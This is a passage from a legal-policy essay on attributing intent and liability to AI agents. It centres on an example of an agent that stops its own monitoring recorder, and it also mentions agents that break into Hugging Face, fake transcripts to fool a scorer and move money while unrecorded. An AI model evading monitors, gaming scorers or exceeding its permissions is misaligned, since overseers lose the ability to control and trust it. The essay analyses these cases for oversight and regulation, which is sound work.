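
But the Act's version of this comparison would often fail outside traffic law. The main American hacking offences require intentional access to a computer, which cannot be established if nothing can be proved about the imagined hacker's mental state. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would therefore have committed no infraction under those offences. Similarly, an agent that diverted a pension fund's money to its own account would not have committed theft. The assumption works on the road because most bad driving is an offence whatever the motive. Legislators who wanted to copy it would first need to write similar rules for agents, such as a ban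 on entering a computer without the owner's permission, whatever the reason.

They would also need a human benchmark. Even for driving, which has examiners and a Highway Code, the Department for Transport reports that "no clear definition" of careful and competent driving emerged when it asked for evidence. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. The department has worked around this by listing behaviours that examiners can test. A regulator could perhaps do the same for an agent that keeps a company's accounts, based on what a careful bookkeeper does. It is much harder to say what a careful person would do if she were one of 1,200 copies of herself sharing a message board.

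A regulator can authorise a car for certain roads, but an AI agent's task can be much broader. An agent told to raise a firm's profits might trade shares, write software and email customers in one afternoon. Regulators could authorise agents for narrower jobs, such as paying invoices under £10,000 to approved suppliers. That could work well for many business agents, although the agents in the July attack also had a narrow task and went beyond it by exploiting flaws that OpenAI had not found.

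Cars' records are also easier to compare. To show with 95% confidence that its cars run fewer than one red light in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 representative red lights without a failure. A hundred cars that each meet 50 a day would reach that number in two months. Overall safety is harder to measure. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department still rejected a numerical target, partly because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. An agent's jobs vary more than junctions do, so 300,000 correctly paid invoices would reveal little about how it would negotiate a lease.

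Immunity for users would be the riskiest part to copy. Priya chose a destination and had no say in how the car treated the lights, but the user of a trading agent can tell it to spoof. If the law protected anyone whose agent was working by itself, a spoofer could avoid liability by giving the instruction and letting the agent carry it out alone. An exception for users who ask for something unlawful would make the rule depend on intent again, though only on the user's intent.

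## Replacements for mental states, compared on one incident

A regulator who cannot find out what an AI system intended can test something else. The stopped recorder is useful for comparing the alternatives because the same server log entry can have three different causes.

In the side-effect version, the agent stops all background processes to free memory, and the recorder happens to be one of them. In the intended version, it stops them because the recorder's reports lower its score. In the new version, the agent asks for a list of the running processes, but malfunctioning software between the agent and the server sends a command to stop them instead. In all three versions, the server receives the same command, the recorder is off for six hours, and nobody loses anything. The company running the agent had given it permission to stop any process.

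| Criterion | Malfunction | Side effect | Intended outcome | Who can verify it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event trigger: the recorder stopped without a person's approval | Met | Met | Met | Anyone with the server's log | Many reports of harmless events, and none of events that nobody thought to list |
| Effects: somebody suffered a loss | Not met | Not met | Not met | Usually the person who suffered it | Misses warnings that happen to do no harm |
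| Counterfactual test: the agent would have left the processes alone if the recorder had already been off | Not met | Not met | Met | Somebody who can rerun the same model in the same situation | Misses intent in an agent that also acts from habit |
| Measured propensity: the agent stops recorders more often than a set rate | Not met, if the fault is rare | Met if memory is often short | Met if reports often cost it points | A developer or auditor who can run many trials | The rate in tests differs from the rate in use |
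| Objective standard: a careful company would have prevented it | Met if testing should have caught the fault | Met if the company should have foreseen the shortage | Met if the company should have noticed what the agent had learned | A court or regulator with the company's documents | Hindsight, and disagreement about what careful companies do |
| Structural duty: no agent may have permission to stop its own recorder | Breached | Breached | Breached | An inspector, even before an incident | Burdens harmless agents and misses ways round the rule |

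After a single incident, only the counterfactual test distinguishes an intended outcome from a side effect. It is also the hardest test to run, because the investigator needs the right model, an accurate copy of the situation and some confidence that the agent doesn't recognise the test. The regret audit for pricing programs is a counterfactual test that needs only logs and a range of costs, but it compares profits and doesn't measure motives.

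The effects test depends on luck. Suppose the agent pays a $40,000 invoice twice while the recorder is off, and the company cannot recover the money. All three versions now meet the test, although what the agent did to the recorder has not changed.

A measured rate is hard to interpret without knowing when the behaviour occurs. If the agent stops the recorder in 30 of 1,000 trial jobs, that 3% rate is consistent with either the side-effect version or the intended one. If all 30 jobs had too little memory, the side-effect version is more likely. An auditor who checks this is starting to apply the counterfactual test as well as measuring a rate.

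Event triggers apply equally to accidents and evasions. This would be a serious fault in a rule that assigns blame, but it matters much less in one meant to get somebody to look at the incident. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 works this way, since it covers conduct that could bypass another company's security, whatever the reason.

### Permissions, logs and names

A structural duty could have prevented the incident. If the agent had no permission to stop the recorder, the server would have refused the command in every version. But an agent whose job is to restart frozen programs at night would then have to wake somebody whenever the recorder froze. The duty also covers only the methods its drafters thought of. For example, an agent that cannot stop the recorder might fill the disk the recorder writes to.

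Better logs would settle part of the question about motive. The server's log records only what the server received. A separate log of what the agent sent would show a request for a list in the malfunction version and a command to stop everything in the other two, so investigators could identify the malfunction without a probe or a theory of intention. This second log should be kept on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

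Someone must also be accountable for what an AI agent does. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on how law has treated nonhuman persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. The law has always worked through human officeholders whom it "can locate, question, prosecute, and replace". AI agents can act without any such person. Britain fills this gap for self-driving cars by requiring each one to have an authorised entity.

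Naming a company is harder when several agents work together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who lets an AI system speed up his home internet. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the change. Arbel and colleagues call connecting each action to a responsible human "thin" identification. If several companies' agents shared a server, the recorder's owner would need thin identification to find out whose agent had stopped the recorder.

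### The case for objective standards

Structural duties have to be written in advance, whereas a general duty of care can cover failures that nobody listed. Ayres and Balkin argue that such a duty should replace states of mind when people use AI. Their argument has six premises:

1. Many areas of law make liability depend on what somebody intended.
2. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. A person might therefore escape liability by having a program do something for her.
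3. Programs are tools that some people use and that affect others, so the law has to settle the duties of the people who design, deploy and use them.
4. The law already knows how to deal with missing or hidden intentions. It can ascribe one, as American tort law does when it treats a person who knew that harm was substantially certain as if he had wanted it. Or it can compare his conduct with a reasonable person's.
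5. The best reasons for requiring a subjective state of mind are to protect human liberty and to avoid scaring people away from innocent conduct. A program has no liberty and cannot be scared.
6. Nobody should owe less care because she has replaced a human agent with an AI one.

They conclude that where the law would hold a human liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, it should hold the people behind a program to a standard of reasonable care. Where the law already demands more, the higher standard stays, so a company that uses AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary (someone legally bound to put the client first) would still owe them the highest care.

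In the recorder example, the company would be responsible if a reasonable company would not have let an agent stop its own recorder. A court could decide this without knowing which version happened.

Gervais and Nay dispute premise 2, calling it a form of "metaphysical denial". But the argument could work without it, because even if AI systems have intentions, a rule that depends on them still lets people escape liability when nobody can reliably establish what they are. Premise 5 is more important and easier to attack.

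#### Too much caution

Fear of liability can lead a company to restrict its chatbot too much, even though the chatbot itself cannot be scared. Suppose a developer is liable whenever carelessness leads its chatbot to invent a crime by a politician. The cheapest precaution may be to block every question about politicians' crimes, including those with true answers. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who sent threatening messages understood that they would frighten somebody, partly out of a similar concern that people who fear a legal mistake may censor themselves.

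Ayres and Balkin reply that a duty of reasonable care does not require perfection. A developer would have to choose training material sensibly, test the model, filter its answers and update it as problems appear. For copyright, they propose a safe harbour in which a company that had done enough to reduce the risk of copying would keep its defence even if some copying still occurred. A similar safe harbour for defamation would give developers less reason to block every question, though somebody would have to decide how much filtering was enough.

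They also consider the public's interest in receiving a program's output. They reply that listeners' interest in hearing a statement does not excuse a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice. This reply is less convincing because the plaintiff in that example has already proved malice, while the objection concerns cases where the plaintiff no longer has to prove it.

#### Accident and wrongdoing

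Another worry is that an objective standard treats an accident like a wrong. Gervais and Nay point out that criminal law uses intent to separate the two and to match punishment to blame.

An objective standard still separates them, but on the basis of the company's conduct. If reasonable care would not have prevented the malfunction, the company is not liable. The standard no longer distinguishes a company that carelessly let its agent avoid supervision from one that wanted this to happen. Ayres and Balkin keep ordinary rules about intent for some human conduct. They would find actual malice, for example, if someone designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true. A court could similarly look for intent in the emails of a manager who told an agent to avoid its recorder.

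Their examples, defamation and copyright, mainly involve civil liability, where the usual consequence is money. The objection is much stronger for crimes. If reasonable care replaced intent in hacking law, an engineer could go to prison for configuring a test badly.

Financial penalties for companies are easier to defend. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill by John Kennedy and Mark Warner that would drop the state-of-mind requirement for some securities violations involving AI. The person responsible would be strictly liable unless he "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. A similar rule for spoofing would cover the small trading firm whose agent learned from an out-of-date law book. The firm would have to show how it had tested the agent, without anyone having to find out why the agent placed its orders.

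#### Agents that owners cannot control

Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans responsible won't deter enough harm. An agent may do harm without asking or telling anybody, and its owner may have had no reasonable way to stop it. They would therefore let AI systems run "algorithmic corporations", which could own property and face lawsuits. Identifiable humans would own each corporation, and every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate. An agent that needed money and computing power to pursue its goals would then have a reason to obey the law, because a court could take both away.

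This proposal does not require finding out what an agent intended by a particular act. It requires groups of agents with reasonably stable goals that respond to losing money, which Arbel and colleagues expect incentives and competition to produce over time. It would do little about an agent that stops recorders out of habit, so in that case the better target is still the company that can retrain the agent or limit its permissions.

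### Intent in a company's systems

A court could keep the intent requirement and look for intent in how a company has organised its work. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, calls this approach "systems intentionality". Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that a company has no mind apart from its systems, policies and practices, so these both reveal and make up its state of mind.

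She compares a company to a cook following a recipe. Someone who creams butter and sugar, adds eggs and flour, and puts the mixture in the oven means to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs or a helper beats them while thinking about something else. A cook who claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes may have made a mistake, but if he produces pancakes every Sunday and never changes the recipe, he means to make pancakes.

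Under Bant's theory, a system exists to produce some coordinated conduct, so a company that runs one intends at least that conduct. Whether the company also intends a particular result depends on the system's features, including omitted steps and default software settings. Bant presumes that a company knows the critical features of its own systems, so a company that calls a result an accident should have to prove it. Repetition and failure to correct the problem count against the company, while correcting it quickly is evidence of a real mistake.

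#### The Australian courts

The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered courses under a government loan scheme and paid recruiters to sign up students. Some recruiters enrolled people who did not understand what they were signing or could not do the course. While the college had safeguards against this, about half the students withdrew before it earned its fee. The college then removed the safeguards, and its earnings rose sharply.

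All seven judges agreed that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* adds that the court did not need evidence that the decision-makers wanted students to suffer.

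Justice Gordon reasoned that the college knew what the recruiters would do, since that was why it had the safeguards. Justice Edelman accepted that it might not have wanted unsuitable students for their own sake, but found that it had chosen them as a means to higher profits. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because if the unsuitable students had been certain to stay enrolled anyway, keeping the safeguards would have been just as profitable.

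The case supports Bant's theory less strongly than the unanimous result suggests. Shortly after the judgment, Bant wrote in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024) that the court had found that companies think and act directly through their systems. In a later article, she wrote more cautiously that two judges used reasoning consistent with her model, that two others arguably agreed with one of them, and that the endorsement was "necessarily partial". Edelman also described a narrower version, in which senior people have authorised the system. Bant objects that this version would let companies deny responsibility for bad practices that everyone followed but no director had approved.

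#### Learned behaviour

Bant's approach would work well if the recorder kept stopping. Suppose it stops every week, the company gets an alert each time, and managers don't change the agent's permissions because jobs finish sooner. After a few months, we could fairly say that the company intends its agent to work unrecorded. This would be true in all three versions, so nobody would need to know what the agent was trying to do.

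Bant accepts that a company will struggle to prove a genuine mistake when it has run a system only once. After one run, nobody can point to repeated failures or to a correction that held up over time.

Her theory also fits written procedures better than learned ones. She says that code "has no autonomy in decision-making" and treats the design of an automated system as evidence of the company's choices. This is persuasive for Coscia's trading programs, which cancelled orders because he wanted them to. The attack on Hugging Face broke the terms of OpenAI's test, so Bant's theory suggests it was a mistake. OpenAI would still have to explain why it let the run continue after the alert on 27 June, but that explanation would be about how it runs its tests and could not show that it had intended a break-in.

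American product liability law sometimes treats a design choice as a substitute for intent. Gervais and Nay discuss *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. At an early stage, the court declined to treat the case as only a dispute about protected speech. In their reading, the important question was whether the company's design had created an unreasonable risk, and the chatbot's lack of consciousness did not settle it. They also argue that if a company programs a chatbot to keep people talking by exploiting their emotional weaknesses, the harm comes from a design that worked. Such a design shows that the company intended the conversations. Whether it also intended the harm is a separate question, which a plaintiff does not have to answer to prove negligence.

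### Operational agency

Bant starts with the organisation and treats its software as part of how it acts. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, start with the AI system and work back to the people who shaped it. They suggest that courts examine three observable features, each standing in for something the law would ask about a person:

- how far the system pursues goals, as a proxy for intent;
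- how far it predicts consequences, as a proxy for foresight;
- what safety measures it has, as a proxy for the standard of care.

The court would add these findings to a diagram of who and what influenced the outcome, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The system would not become a legal person. In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful, and neither the user nor the developer chose what to copy. Mukherjee and Chang want to look past the agents' independence to the human decisions behind it.

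In the recorder incident, the diagram would connect the command to whoever gave the agent its permission, whoever wrote the faulty software and whoever chose the reward. This would be particularly useful if three companies were involved. The proxy for foresight could also help, because a transcript might show that the agent knew the recorder would stop.

The proxy for intent is less helpful because the agent pursues its goals equally well in the memory version and the reports version. To tell them apart, a court would have to find out which goal the command served, which again requires the counterfactual test. Chiappetta and Mahari's score for general intentionality has the same limitation. Safety measures are the easiest of the three features to document, and they are mainly evidence of what people did.

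### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken a smaller step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316), which the governor approved in October 2025. The law stops OpenAI from blaming its agents in the LASST lawsuit. The law firm Baker Botts describes its prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which contains the rule, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis (2025), late amendments clarified how the bill affects defences and evidence.

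Suppose a customer loses money because the recorder was off, and sues the company for negligence. The customer still has to prove her case, but the company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. In the malfunction version, the company can blame the supplier of the faulty software, and in the intended version, it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent had learned.

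The barred argument may differ only slightly from a permitted one. "The agent decided this by itself" is not a defence, but "we could not have foreseen that the agent would decide this" may help to show that the company was careful. Companies will presumably prefer the second argument, but to make it they must discuss their own testing and supervision, for which they should have records.

### What intent can predict

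The best reason to keep asking about intent is that the answer helps to predict what an agent will do next. An agent that stopped its recorder to escape supervision may try again by another method. An agent that needed memory has no reason to. The cause of the incident therefore determines which repair will work:

| Repair | Malfunction | Side effect | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the faulty software | Solves the problem | No effect | No effect |
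| Add memory | No effect | Solves the problem | No effect |
| Remove permission to stop the recorder | Keeps the recorder on | Keeps the recorder on | Keeps it on until the agent finds another way to block the reports |

A company that mistakes the intended version for the side effect would buy more memory, see the recorder stop again, and have lost time.

The argument is right about adaptation but weaker on repetition, because accidents can recur too. If the faulty software runs on 4,000 servers and stops each server's recorder once a year, about eleven recorders will stop each day. An agent that wants to escape supervision, however, might see a good opportunity only once. Frequent incidents are therefore weak evidence of intent, and may just mean that a widely used program has a bug.

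A regulator who doesn't want to rule on intent can measure adaptation directly. Suppose the company removes the agent's permission to stop the recorder. Testers then run 1,000 jobs in which reports lower the agent's score and 1,000 in which they don't. The reports fail to arrive in 40 of the first group and 2 of the second. The agent evidently finds ways to block reports when they lower its score, and the company should not let it work unsupervised. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the agent has a mind or what it was trying to do on the day of the incident.

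This is a good reply, but it keeps more of the idea of intent than it seems to. The testers checked whether the agent changes its behaviour when the reports stop mattering, which is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intent. A rule written this way can state the conditions, the number of runs and an acceptable rate, so a company and a regulator that disagree about the word "intent" could still agree on the count.

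#### Rare and one-time acts

Counting works badly when the act is rare. If an agent blocks its reports once in 100,000 jobs, a test of 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Testers would need about 300,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, just as a carmaker would need 300,000 red lights. Unlike the carmaker, they may not know which circumstances to include in the test. If the agent blocks reports only when a real payment is waiting, it could complete a million jobs with pretend payments without blocking any.

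An agent has no reason to repeat some acts. Suppose it stops its recorder for one hour, moves $3 million to an account it controls, and never stops the recorder again because it has what it needed. The count of stoppages in later jobs is zero, just as it would be if someone had repaired a malfunction. If the agent's transcript from the day before contains a plan to stop the recorder during the transfer, that plan is far more informative than the count, because it suggests that other copies of the model might do the same if they had the chance.

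Testers may also be unable to run the model at all, as happened with the research model after the attack on Hugging Face.

Evidence about purpose is therefore most useful when there are few events to count. It is also least reliable then, because the investigator has one transcript and cannot check her reading of it against other cases. Such evidence is enough to justify keeping the model away from payments for a while, but it would be a poor basis for a large fine.

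### Reporting first, motives later

Legislators could use observable events to decide what a company must report, and consider intent only when deciding how to respond. Chiappetta and Mahari make a related proposal for stricter oversight of systems that score higher on general intentionality, but their score describes a system and does not depend on an incident. The rule suggested here is an inference from the cases, particularly from what went wrong with SB 53.

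Such a rule might require a report whenever an agent stops, alters or avoids the record of its own work and no person had approved that particular act. If general approval were enough, the company in the example could say that it had approved everything when it gave the agent permission to stop any process. The company would also have to keep the transcripts, the prompts and the exact version of the model until the regulator has finished with them.

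The cause would matter at the next stage:

- After a malfunction, the company would correct the software and check its other servers.
- After a side effect, it would add memory or restrict the agent's permissions.
- After an intended evasion, it would keep the agent out of unsupervised work until tests showed that it had stopped looking for ways round the recorder.

If the evidence did not settle the cause, the regulator could treat the incident as an evasion unless the company showed otherwise. Bant would place a similar burden on a company that claims a mistake, and Google DeepMind's framework calls for more safeguards when the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of control. Convicting a person this way would be unfair, but restricting a program's permissions is much less severe. A company that expects trouble if it finds intent also has a reason not to investigate. The presumption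 would remove that reason, because the company would face the same restrictions if it didn't investigate.

A rule like this would have applied to OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI would have had to report the faked transcripts without deciding whether tricking an automated scorer counts as deceiving a company. Only the response would have depended on whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer. The break-in would need another trigger, such as entering a computer without its owner's permission.

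The main drawback is the number of reports. If a company's agents do a million jobs a day and run short of memory in one of every 10,000, the recorder might stop a hundred times a day for the same routine reason. The regulator could accept a monthly total for events that the company attributes to one cause, then choose twenty at random and read the transcripts. A company that had hidden evasions among the memory problems would risk discovery, but the risk would be small if the evasions were rare. If 1% of the events were evasions, a random sample of twenty would include at least one about 18% of the time.

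People's intentions would matter as much as before. An engineer who deleted a transcript to avoid a report would face the same questions as anyone else accused of destroying evidence, and a court could use her messages and her colleagues' testimony to answer them.
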